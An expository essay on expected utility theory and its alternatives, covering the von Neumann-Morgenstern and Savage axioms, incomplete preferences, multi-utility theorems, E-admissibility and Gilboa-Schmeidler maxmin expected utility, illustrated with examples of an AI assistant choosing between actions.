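# Incomplete Preferences, Imprecise Probabilities and Other Alternatives to Expected Utility in AI Decision-Making

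## Expected utility and the axioms behind it

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists rely on it. It represents an agent (such as a person, company or program) by a probability for each way things might turn out and a utility, which is a number for how good each outcome would be. An option's expected utility is the average of its utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the rule is to choose an option with the highest expected utility. Some rival theories replace the single probability distribution with a set of them, some replace the single utility function with a set, and others keep both but rank options by something other than expected utility.

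The rule is much older than its modern justification. Early probability theorists valued a gamble by its average payoff in money. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, recounts how the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli attacked this practice in 1738, and illustrates the problem with a one-time wager: win 21,000 dollars or lose 20,000, with equal chances. The average gain is 500 dollars, but many prudent people would refuse. Bernoulli instead averaged the subjective value of wealth, which rises more and more slowly as wealth grows, and by that measure refusing makes sense. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified averaging utilities by starting from an agent's preferences. They proved that any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions, called axioms, chooses as if it were averaging some set of utilities.

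### A choice between two actions

Suppose that on a Wednesday a user tells an AI assistant to book a flight to Lisbon "next Friday", which could mean in two days or in nine. The assistant can book the nearer date now, or it can ask first. The best outcome is booking the right flight without asking, the worst is booking the wrong flight, and booking the right flight after asking is in between. Say the probability that the user means the nearer Friday is 0.6.

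Booking is then a lottery, which in this theory means any list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. Asking is also a lottery, with a single certain outcome. $A \succeq B$ means that the agent ranks $A$ at least as high as $B$. If $B \succeq A$ also holds, the agent is indifferent between them; if not, the agent strictly prefers $A$, written $A \succ B$. For software, "prefers" means only that the program ranks options this way.

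The order of the three outcomes does not settle what to do. One also needs to know how far apart they are, and gambles can measure that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed to look for a break-even point: the chance of the best outcome (with the worst outcome otherwise) at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the middle outcome for certain. Suppose the assistant's break-even point is 0.75. Give the wrong flight utility 0 and the right flight with no question utility 1. The right flight after a question then has utility 0.75, and

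$$EU(\text{book}) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6, \qquad EU(\text{ask}) = 0.75.$$

The assistant should ask. If the break-even point were 0.5, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but booking would have the higher expected utility, at 0.6 compared with 0.5 for asking.

The choice of 0 and 1 as end points is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. If we multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, the actions score 3.4 and 4, in the same order as before. Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant and adding any constant never changes the ranking of lotteries, and only the properties of utilities that such rescaling preserves are meaningful.

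### The four axioms

Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be any lotteries, and let $pA + (1-p)C$ be the lottery that yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are as follows.

- Completeness: $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$. Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$.
- Independence: for every $C$ and every $p$ with $0 < p \le 1$, $A \succeq B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succeq pB + (1-p)C$. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking.
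- Continuity, or the Archimedean axiom: if $A \succ B \succ C$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 such that $pA + (1-p)C \succ B \succ qA + (1-q)C$. No outcome is so much better or worse than another that no probability can offset the difference.

The theorem, for a finite set of outcomes: an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

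$$A \succeq B \iff \sum_o p_A(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o p_B(o)\,u(o),$$

where $p_A(o)$ is the probability that lottery $A$ yields outcome $o$. The function $u$ is unique apart from the rescalings just described.

Completeness and transitivity together rank all the options in a single order, with ties allowed. For a finite set of options, they are enough to assign numbers that represent this order, though not the distances between options. Completeness is necessary because any two numbers can be compared. If each option has a single utility, two options cannot be incomparable, meaning that the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent. How much the axiom demands depends on what a preference is. For an economist who equates preference with choice, completeness holds automatically, since a program that must act will always pick something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that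 most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat preference as a judgement, which an agent may not have for every pair of options. Its example is whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

Transitivity also has awkward cases, though it looks safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes Warren Quinn's example, in which a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each setting is imperceptibly more painful than the one below, and he earns 10,000 dollars for every step up. He can sensibly prefer each setting to the one before it and still prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000, which is agony. The philosopher John Broome thinks transitivity is part of what "better" means, so preferences that track betterness cannot form a cycle. Others point out that a trader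 could charge such a man for trading around the cycle (a money pump).

Continuity makes the break-even point possible. Together with the other axioms, it guarantees that every outcome between the worst and the best is exactly as good as some gamble on those two, and so has a finite utility. Many people object that no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for 10 dollars, yet they accept a small chance of death when they cross a road to pick up a 10-dollar note. A designer who wants an absolute prohibition, such as "never delete the user's files, whatever the benefit", faces the same difficulty. Nearly every action carries some tiny chance of deleting a file, so if no benefit could outweigh that chance, it would decide almost every choice.

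Expected utility averages the utilities of outcomes because of the independence axiom. Suppose we replace each outcome $o$ in a lottery with its matching gamble, which yields the best outcome with probability $u(o)$ and the worst otherwise. By independence, the agent is indifferent between the original lottery and the new one, whose prizes are gambles. The theorem also assumes that the agent treats a compound gamble and its multiplied-out version alike, so we can multiply the probabilities through. This leaves only the best and worst outcomes, with the best at probability $\sum_o p(o)\,u(o)$. By independence again, the agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one. The agent therefore ranks lotteries by this sum, which is their expected utility.

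In the flight example, independence means that a 10 per cent chance of the airline's site being down cannot change the choice between booking and asking if the result would then be the same either way. This seems hard to deny, but the axiom also rules out letting the weight of an outcome depend on what else might have happened, as many people do in the lotteries that Maurice Allais devised in 1953.

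### When the probabilities are not given

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known. This is reasonable if the 0.6 above comes from good records of what users meant. Often, though, such a number is only a degree of confidence, or subjective probability, and one can ask where it comes from and why it should obey the rules of probability.

Leonard Savage, a statistician, derived it from preferences in 1954. In his setting the world is in one of several states that the agent does not control, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. Offer an agent the same prize on either of two events: the event it would rather bet on is the one it treats as more likely. Savage's six axioms make this idea work. One is completeness and transitivity together. Another, the sure-thing principle, is the counterpart of independence: when two acts give the same outcome in some states, those states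 have no bearing on which act is better. Two more keep beliefs apart from desires, so that the state does not alter the ranking of outcomes and the size of the prize does not alter which event the agent bets on. The agent must also not be indifferent between everything, and it must be possible to divide the states into events of arbitrarily small probability. From these Savage obtained a unique probability function $P$, and a utility function unique up to rescaling, with

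$$f \succeq g \iff \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

(The sum suits a handful of relevant states; the general theorem uses an integral.)

Savage gets all this from preferences alone by making strong assumptions about what the agent has preferences over. He counts every assignment of outcomes to states as an act, including those no real act could produce. For example, if one outcome is "the flight the user meant, on the nearer Friday", the theory needs an act that delivers it even in the state where the user meant the later Friday, which is a contradiction. Describing outcomes more coarsely removes the contradiction, but then how good an outcome is may well depend on the state, which Savage's theory does not allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the sure-thing principle is reasonable only if the acts do not affect how likely the states are. An assistant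 can easily break this condition, because asking the user a question might prompt them to open a calendar and change the date.

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found an easier route in 1963. In each state, their acts yield a lottery with known chances, like a bet on a horse race whose prize is a spin of a roulette wheel. This allows them to reuse the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. They add two conditions, which the article *Anscombe-Aumann subjective expected utility model* lists as monotonicity (an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall) and non-triviality (the agent is not indifferent between all acts). The result is again a unique probability distribution and a utility function unique up to rescaling, and a finite number of states is enough. The roulette wheel can also be used to measure the agent's subjective probabilities. If the agent is indifferent between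 winning a prize if the user means the nearer Friday and winning the same prize with a 60 per cent chance on the wheel, its subjective probability that the user means the nearer Friday is 0.6. The whole approach assumes that a single number can represent how likely the agent thinks an event is, and people's choices in Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

### What the theorems leave open

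All of these are representation theorems, which prove that preferences obeying a list of axioms can be represented by a formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Lyle Zynda, sets out the usual argument based on such theorems in three premises. The first is that rational preferences obey the axioms. The second, which is the only one the theorems prove, is that there are probabilities and utilities that fit anyone whose preferences obey the axioms. The third is that anyone whom they fit really has those probabilities and utilities.

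An agent's choices don't show whether it calculates expected utility. In the flight example, an assistant with one fixed instruction, "book if at least three in four such guesses turn out right, otherwise ask", makes the same choices as an assistant that multiplies probabilities by utilities and adds the results. *Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, treats expected utility as a way of assessing the results of a decision procedure and does not suggest that the agent does the calculation.

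Choices also do not determine probabilities and utilities separately. If we replace the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.5, and multiply all utilities by 1.2 in the state where the user means the nearer Friday and by 0.8 in the other, every act keeps the same expected utility, including 0.6 for booking and 0.75 for asking. Savage's probability is unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state, and no record of choices can confirm that assumption. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) conclude that we cannot use representation theorems to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are, or to justify the rule of maximising expected utility. These limits are an obstacle to inferring an AI's beliefs and goals from its behaviour.

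The claim about rationality also needs support from outside the theorem. One old defence is that over many independent repetitions of a gamble, the average gain almost certainly comes close to the expected value. But many important choices happen only once, and repeated choices may not be independent. An assistant with a million users repeats its choices, but it may misread the same phrase in the same way every time. The axioms may also forbid too little, because almost any behaviour can satisfy them if there is enough freedom in how outcomes are described. For example, an apparent violation of independence can disappear if "wrong flight, when a question would have prevented it" is counted as a separate outcome from "wrong flight".

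So it matters whether someone uses the axioms to describe or to prescribe. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) gives the example of a recruiter whose past decisions were biased against some social group. A descriptive model should reproduce the bias, because it is meant to match what the recruiter does, whereas a normative model of how the recruiter ought to choose should contradict the data. AI designers can also build an axiom into a system or deliberately leave it out.

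In machine learning, a reward function usually takes the place of the utility function. It assigns a number to each step of an AI's behaviour. The AI's policy maps what it has observed to its next action, or to probabilities for its next actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. This is expected utility maximisation if the outcome is a whole history of steps and the utility is its total reward. For a task like "give a helpful answer", nobody knows how to write the reward down, so developers have people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A model learns to score the picked answers higher, and its score serves as the reward. Because the scores are numbers, they rank answers completely and transitively, even if people's judgements had gaps or cycles.

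The judgements are not very steady either. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues on two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at 750,000 dollars a year and a partial one at 250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48 per cent took the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead named the cost at which the two programmes would be equally good, and only 12 per cent gave answers that implied a preference for the full clean-up. Comparison data therefore depend partly on how the question was asked.

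### What replaces each axiom

Preferences that violate one of the axioms can usually still be represented by a formula. Fishburn devotes much of his book to theories that allow violations of independence or transitivity but keep most of the mathematics. The philosopher Lara Buchak replaces the sure-thing principle with a weaker one and obtains risk-weighted expected utility. This theory belongs to the rank-dependent family, in which an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the option's possible outcomes. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, points out that John Rawls's maximin rule, which considers only the worst possible outcome, is an extreme case of such weighting. Each representation in the table still needs the remaining axioms, sometimes in an adjusted form.

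| Axiom dropped or weakened | What replaces the single expected utility | How two options compare |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, with known probabilities | A set of utility functions (multi-utility representation) | The agent prefers $A$ to $B$ exactly when every function in the set favours $A$ |
| Completeness, with probabilities not given | One utility function and a set of probability distributions (credal set) | The agent prefers $A$ to $B$ exactly when $A$ has the higher expected utility under every distribution |
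| Transitivity, with independence also weakened | A function $\varphi(A,B)$ of pairs of lotteries, with $\varphi(B,A) = -\varphi(A,B)$ | The agent prefers $A$ to $B$ exactly when $\varphi(A,B) > 0$, so circles can occur |
| Independence or the sure-thing principle, with a single probability distribution | Rank-dependent or risk-weighted expected utility | The higher total wins, after a transformation of the probability of doing at least so well |
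| Independence, with probabilities not given | A credal set with maxmin expected utility | The option with the higher minimum expected utility over the set wins |
| Continuity | An ordered list of utility functions | Expected utility on the first function decides, and later functions only break ties |

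## Incomplete preferences and sets of utility functions

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how mortgages work, and the assistant can give either a long, thorough answer or a two-line summary. A reader who wants detail would score the long answer 10 and the summary 4. A reader in a hurry would score them 2 and 9. We can write the long answer as $A=(10,2)$ and the summary as $B=(4,9)$. If the assistant ranks one answer above another only when both kinds of reader would, it has no preference between $A$ and $B$.

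So far the assistant might be indifferent between $A$ and $B$. We can test this by improving the long answer slightly. Fixing an error and cutting a repeated sentence makes it better for both readers, giving $A^+=(11,3)$. The assistant prefers $A^+$ to $A$, so if it were indifferent between $A$ and $B$, transitivity would require it to prefer $A^+$ to $B$. But it still has no preference between $A^+$ and $B$, since the hurried reader would much rather have the summary. So $A$ and $B$ are incomparable for the assistant.

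Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) illustrates it with Joseph Raz's choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but a slightly improved legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one either, so the original two can't be equally good. According to the encyclopedia, there is a hint of the argument, applied to preferences, in Savage's 1954 work, and a full version in a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa.

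Gustafsson (2013) objects that some of the comparisons in this argument might be indeterminate. The argument works only if we can reject as false the claim that the improved legal career is better than the musical one, and we can't do that if there is no fact about whether it is. *The small improvement argument* (2008) similarly objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in phrases like "better than". Ruth Chang agrees that neither option is better in such cases and that they aren't equally good, but thinks they can still be comparable, because they may stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par".

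These disputes matter more for a theory of value than for a description of an agent's preferences. An agent that regards two options as on a par neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, so the options are incomparable in the sense used here. A set of utility functions can also model vagueness, if each function represents one acceptable way of making "better" precise.

### Conflicting values and undetectable differences

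The assistant's preferences have gaps because two considerations conflict. Gaps can also appear when there is only one consideration, if the agent cannot detect small differences in it. Luce introduced a model of this in 1956, the semiorder. In its simplest form it has one utility function $u$ and a threshold $\delta > 0$, with

$$A \succ B \iff u(A) > u(B) + \delta.$$

Suppose an assistant scores answers on a single scale and ignores any gap of 1 point or less. Answer $P$ scores 5, $Q$ scores 5.5, and $P^+$, an improved version of $P$, scores 6.2. The assistant prefers $P^+$ to $P$ but has no preference between $Q$ and either of them. The mortgage answers have the same pattern, so the small-improvement test rules out ordinary indifference but doesn't show that values conflict.

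A second improvement distinguishes the two cases. If the assistant prefers $P^{++}$ to $P^+$, then $P^{++}$ is more than two thresholds above $P$. $Q$ is at most one threshold above $P$, so the assistant must prefer $P^{++}$ to $Q$. In general, if a semiorder has $X \succ Y \succ Z$, any fourth option is either worse than $X$ or better than $Z$. The mortgage answers violate this condition, because when the long answer improves again, to $A^{++}=(12,4)$, the summary is still neither worse than $A^{++}$ nor better than $A$. However much the long answer improves, it is not better than the summary as long as the hurried reader scores the long answer below 9.

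The two kinds of gap also need different remedies. A more accurate scoring model might lower the threshold, but measuring the two readers' scores more accurately would not show how much weight to give each reader. Thresholds also conflict with the independence axiom. An agent with a threshold of 1 prefers an answer that is 2 points better than another. But if it must choose between a 10 per cent chance of the better answer and a 10 per cent chance of the worse one, with the same result otherwise, the expected scores differ by only 0.2 and it has no preference.

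Sometimes a person's preferences look incomplete only because an observer doesn't know all of them. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that treat one option as necessarily preferred to another when every preference model consistent with the person's statements ranks it higher. Suppose options are scored on three criteria, and we know only that she prefers $(0,0,2)$ to $(0,4,0)$ and that a criterion on which two options tie makes no difference. Then she must prefer $(3,0,2)$ to $(3,4,0)$, but we can't tell how she ranks $(1,1,1)$ and $(0,2,2)$. She may have a firm preference between them, which we could learn by asking her.

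By contrast, some rules leave pairs of options unranked even when we know everything about the rules. In Cailloux and Destercke's simplified voting rule with a veto, $x$ ranks at least as high as $y$ if it is at least as good on two of three criteria and not worse by 2 or more on any. Under this rule $(0,0,2)$ and $(1,1,0)$ are incomparable. The first is better on only one criterion. The second is better on two, but it is vetoed because it is 2 points worse on the third.

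### The multi-utility theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" whether the completeness axiom is an appropriate idealisation (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). Aumann (1962) developed the first systematic theory without the axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He considered all the axioms unrealistic as descriptions of people, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

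Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, at least one utility function agrees with all the preferences the agent does have. For the mortgage answers, we could add the two readers' scores, which gives $A$ 12, $B$ 13 and $A^+$ 14. This correctly ranks $A^+$ above $A$, but it also ranks $B$ between them, although the assistant has no such preference. So we can't tell from a single utility function which of its rankings the agent holds.

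A set of functions can. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the theorem that economists now usually cite. In the version for a finite number of outcomes, take a relation $\succeq$ on lotteries that satisfies transitivity and independence, ranks every lottery at least as high as itself, and meets a continuity condition. All of this holds if and only if there is a non-empty set $U$ of utility functions such that

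$$p \succeq q \iff \sum_o p(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o q(o)\,u(o) \quad \text{for every } u \in U.$$

The agent is indifferent if every function in $U$ gives the two lotteries the same expected utility. It strictly prefers $p$ if no function gives $p$ a lower expected utility than the other lottery and at least one gives it a higher one. If one function gives $p$ a higher expected utility and another gives it a lower one, the lotteries are incomparable.

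The continuity condition requires that if one mixture ranks at least as high as another for proportions arbitrarily close to some value, it also does so at that value. The Archimedean axiom would be too strong here. Suppose two utility functions give the scores $X=(2,1)$, $Y=(1,1)$ and $Z=(0,0)$. The agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$. The axiom requires some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ to be better than $Y$, but any chance of $Z$ lowers the mixture's second score below 1. Dropping completeness therefore requires changing at least one other axiom.

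The proof is geometric. By independence, whether $p \succeq q$ depends only on the difference $p-q$, which is the shift in each outcome's probability when $p$ replaces $q$. The agent accepts this shift if $p \succeq q$. If it accepts a shift, it also accepts any larger or smaller shift in the same direction, and if it accepts two shifts, it accepts their sum. The accepted shifts therefore form a convex cone, a shape like a wedge with its point at zero. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is an intersection of half-spaces, each containing exactly the shifts that don't lower the expected value of some utility function. These functions make up $U$. If preferences are complete and the agent is not indifferent between everything, the cone is a half-space, so a single function is enough.

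The set $U$ is not quite unique. We can rescale each function as before, and we can also add any weighted average of functions in the set, because an option that is at least as good as another under both $u_1$ and $u_2$ is at least as good under every weighted average of them. Leonetti (2022) proves in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* that two sets represent the same preferences only if they become identical once we include all such rescalings and averages, along with their limits.

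Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok extend the theorem to many infinite sets of outcomes by assuming a stronger continuity condition. They also asked whether it holds for all lotteries with finitely many possible prizes. Leonetti found that it does if the prizes come from a finite or countably infinite set, but can fail if they come from an uncountable one, such as the set of all real numbers. McCarthy and colleagues find the same difference between countable and uncountable sets in a more abstract setting, and show that the theorem holds in many uncountable cases if an additional axiom is assumed. If a program describes each outcome with a finite string of symbols, there are only countably many outcomes, so the problem does not arise.

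### When beliefs are indeterminate as well

So far we have taken the probabilities as known. An agent may also be unsure how likely the states of the world are, and then both its beliefs and its utilities can be indeterminate. The simplest representation uses a set of probability distributions and a separate set of utility functions, and ranks one option above another only if every pairing of a distribution with a utility function agrees. With $r$ utility functions and $s$ distributions, this means comparing $rs$ expected utilities, as *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) notes. If one of the sets has only one member, only beliefs or only utilities are indeterminate. Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni gave axioms for representations of this kind in 2013.

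A set of probability distributions and a separate set of utility functions don't record which beliefs go with which values. Suppose an assistant advises a committee and prefers one option to another only when every member does. Each member has a probability distribution and a utility function, and there is no reason to combine one member's probabilities with another's utilities. The natural representation is a set of probability-utility pairs. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane provided axioms for this representation in 1995.

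Such a set need not be convex, meaning that averaging two pairs in the set may give a pair that doesn't belong there. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, discusses an example of theirs that we can use to see why. There are two states, and three prizes: the worst, with utility 0, the best, with utility 1, and a middle prize whose utility is in dispute. One committee member gives state 1 probability 0.1 and the middle prize utility 0.1. Another gives them 0.3 and 0.4. Now consider two lotteries:

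- $X$ yields the middle prize in state 1. In state 2 it yields the best prize with probability 0.05 and the worst otherwise.
- $Y$ yields the best prize with probability 0.5 in state 1 and the worst otherwise. In state 2 it yields the worst.

| Probability of state 1, utility of middle prize | Expected utility of $X$ | Expected utility of $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| First member: 0.1, 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.05 |
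| Second member: 0.3, 0.4 | 0.155 | 0.15 |
| Averages: 0.2, 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Both members prefer $X$, but someone with their average probability and average utility would prefer $Y$. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, and the average of two products generally differs from the product of two averages. Here the member who thinks state 1 more likely also values the middle prize more, and averaging probabilities and utilities separately ignores this correlation. Combining the second member's probability with the first member's utility favors $Y$ even more strongly, since the expected utility of $X$ falls to 0.065 while that of $Y$ stays at 0.15. An assistant that stored beliefs and utilities in separate sets would therefore lose the committee's shared preference for $X$.

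We can instead average the products of probability and utility. In state 1, the product for the middle prize is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ for the first member and $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$ for the second, an average of 0.065. Dividing by the average probability of 0.2 gives the middle prize a utility of 0.325. The same calculation for state 2 gives about 0.231. This average preserves every preference the two members share, but it makes the prize's utility depend on the state, so it is not an ordinary probability-utility pair.

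Nau uses these state-dependent averages to recover the geometry of the multi-utility theorem. If we drop completeness and the axiom that prizes are ranked the same way in every state, a convex set of state-dependent utilities represents the agent. Restoring the usual state-independence axiom guarantees only that this set contains at least one ordinary pair. The axiom carries rankings of prizes over from one event to another, so it has little effect when the agent ranks few prizes. In one of Nau's examples, every ordinary pair that fits the agent's stated judgements gives a particular lottery an expected utility of at least 0.564, but the usual axioms imply only that the lottery is worth at least 0.5. He proposes a stronger version of the axiom that closes this gap, so that the agent's preferences are exactly the ones shared by all the ordinary pairs in some set.

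### From preferences to choices

An assistant with incomplete preferences still has to give some answer. Suppose it could also give a medium-length answer, $C=(6,5)$. Let $w$ be the weight on the reader who wants detail and $1-w$ the weight on the reader in a hurry.

| Option | Reader who wants detail | Reader in a hurry | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$: long answer | 10 | 2 | $2+8w$ |
| $A^+$: improved long answer | 11 | 3 | $3+8w$ |
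| $B$: two-line summary | 4 | 9 | $9-5w$ |
| $C$: medium-length answer | 6 | 5 | $5+w$ |

Maximality permits an option unless some single other option is better under every function in the set. It rules out $A$ because $A^+$ is better for both readers. It permits $C$ because the hurried reader prefers $C$ to $A^+$ and the other reader prefers $C$ to $B$.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it is best under at least one function in the set. Suppose the set includes every weighted average of the two readers' utilities. $C$ scores at least as high as $A^+$ only if $w$ is at most $2/7$, and at least as high as $B$ only if $w$ is at least $2/3$. No weight meets both conditions, so $C$ is not E-admissible, even though it is maximal.

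*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example with the same structure for indeterminate beliefs. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 for certain. If the probability of the event can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, no option has a higher expected value than another across the whole range. But at each probability, at least one of the two bets has an expected value of 0.5 or more, so the certain 0.4 is never best.

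Whether it is a mistake to choose $C$ depends partly on whether the assistant can randomise. Tossing a coin between $A^+$ and $B$ has expected scores of $(7.5, 6)$, which is better than $C$ for both readers. If the coin toss is also an option, maximality rules out $C$ too. Schervish and colleagues cite Peter Walley's general result that the two rules agree when the agent can choose any mixture of its options and the set of probabilities is convex and includes its boundary. An agent that accepts independence and takes the readers' scores as utilities prefers the coin toss to $C$. Anyone who still favours $C$ as a compromise that serves neither reader very badly must therefore reject the scores as utilities or reject the independence axiom.

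Both rules are choice functions, which take any menu of options and return the ones that the agent may choose. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use choice functions to describe a person whom an AI is trying to help, because assuming that an observer sees choices is more realistic than assuming that it sees preferences.

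If we know the whole choice function, we can repeat the small-improvement test by changing the menu. Maximality permits both options from $\{A,B\}$, but adding $A^+$ rules out $A$ and not $B$. This could not happen if the agent had a complete and transitive ranking. Two options that are both best on a small menu would then be equally good, so they would have to remain or drop out together when the menu grows. Economists call this requirement property beta.

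Comparing options two at a time is not enough to recover the choice function. In each of the pairs $\{A^+,B\}$, $\{A^+,C\}$ and $\{B,C\}$, maximality and E-admissibility both permit both options. The two rules disagree only when all three options are available, so a developer who asked people only about these pairs could not tell which rule people were following.

Knowing all of the preferences between lotteries is not enough to determine which options are E-admissible. Suppose the medium-length answer scores $(7,7)$ instead. If the set contains just the two readers' own utility functions, this answer is not E-admissible, because $A^+$ is best under one function and $B$ under the other. If the set also contains their weighted averages, the answer is best whenever $w$ is strictly between 0.4 and 0.5. By the uniqueness result, both sets represent the same preferences. A designer who wants to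 use E-admissibility must therefore decide, on grounds other than preferences between lotteries, which averages count as acceptable ways of weighing the readers.

The choice function may still permit several options. In Nau's view, an agent should choose a preferred option if there is one, but it need not prefer the option it chooses. An assistant could pick a permitted answer at random, always pick the shortest, or ask the user, so assistants with identical preferences can behave differently. Random picking can also look like inconsistency, since, as Benavoli and colleagues point out, someone who has to choose between incomparable options may reverse her choice when she sees them again.

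The freedom to pick either of two unranked options matters most when an agent makes a series of choices. An assistant might replace $A^+$ with $B$, and later replace $B$ with $A$, without choosing an answer it ranks below its current one. It would still end up with $A$, which it ranks below $A^+$, so a theory of incomplete preferences needs an account of how earlier choices constrain later ones. Missing preferences can also be useful. POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories), a proposal for agents that accept shutdown, by design leaves an agent without preferences between histories of different lengths.

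## Sets of probabilities and the rules for acting on them

An agent can know exactly what it wants and still have little idea how likely the outcomes are. Daniel Ellsberg devised the standard example, in which an urn holds 90 balls. Of these, 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. In the version on EconPort, an online economics library, a bet pays 100 dollars if it wins and nothing otherwise. We assign these outcomes utilities 1 and 0 and write $b$ for the probability of drawing black. We know only that $b$ lies between 0 and 2/3.

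| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | $1/3$ |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | $b$ |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | $1-b$ |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | $2/3$ |

The usual choices are red over black, and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. No value of $b$ fits both, since the first choice requires $b$ to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. Changing the utility function doesn't help, because all four bets have the same two outcomes.

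These choices violate the sure-thing principle. The bets on red and black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If both paid 100 dollars on yellow, they would become the other pair of bets, so the principle requires the same preference in both pairs. But the change gives the black bet a known chance of winning and makes the red bet's chance unknown. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, regarded such choices as deliberate and thought that many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's axioms in these situations. The pattern may be weaker than its fame suggests. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the points at which people are indifferent between bets with known and unknown chances, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon.

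A set of probabilities can explain the usual choices. Suppose the agent's credal set contains every distribution with $b$ between 0 and 2/3. Under maxmin expected utility, the agent values each bet at its lowest expected utility over the set, which is 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for red-or-yellow and 2/3 for black-or-yellow. These values give both of the usual preferences. The minimum for black comes from the distribution with no black balls, and the minimum for red-or-yellow comes from a different one, with no yellow balls.

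### The axioms behind maxmin

The axioms for this rule date from 1989, when Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, replaced the independence axiom with two weaker conditions. They keep Anscombe and Aumann's setting, in which acts yield a lottery in each state, and the other axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity, monotonicity and non-triviality. The two new conditions are:

- Certainty-independence: $f \succ g$ if and only if $\alpha f + (1-\alpha)h \succ \alpha g + (1-\alpha)h$, for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1 and every act $h$ that yields the same lottery in all states.
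- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, any mixture of them is at least as good as $f$.

All the axioms except non-triviality hold if and only if there are a utility function $u$ and a non-empty, closed and convex set $C$ of distributions such that

$$f \succeq g \iff \min_{P\in C} E_P[u(f)] \;\ge\; \min_{P\in C} E_P[u(g)],$$

where $E_P[u(f)]$ is the expected utility of $f$ under $P$. Non-triviality makes $C$ unique.

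The urn example shows why full independence must be dropped. The agent prefers the red bet to the black bet, but its preference reverses when each is mixed half and half with a bet on yellow. The red-yellow mixture gives an even chance of the prize if the ball is red or yellow, and its lowest expected utility is 1/6. The black-yellow mixture gives an even chance if the ball is black or yellow, so its expected utility is 1/3 whatever the composition. The yellow bet hedges the black bet because it does well in exactly the compositions where black does badly. Certainty-independence allows this reversal because it applies only to mixtures with acts that yield the same lottery in every state, and those acts cannot hedge anything. Uncertainty aversion is the condition that hedging never hurts, and here the agent values the black and yellow bets at 0 each but their mixture at 1/3.

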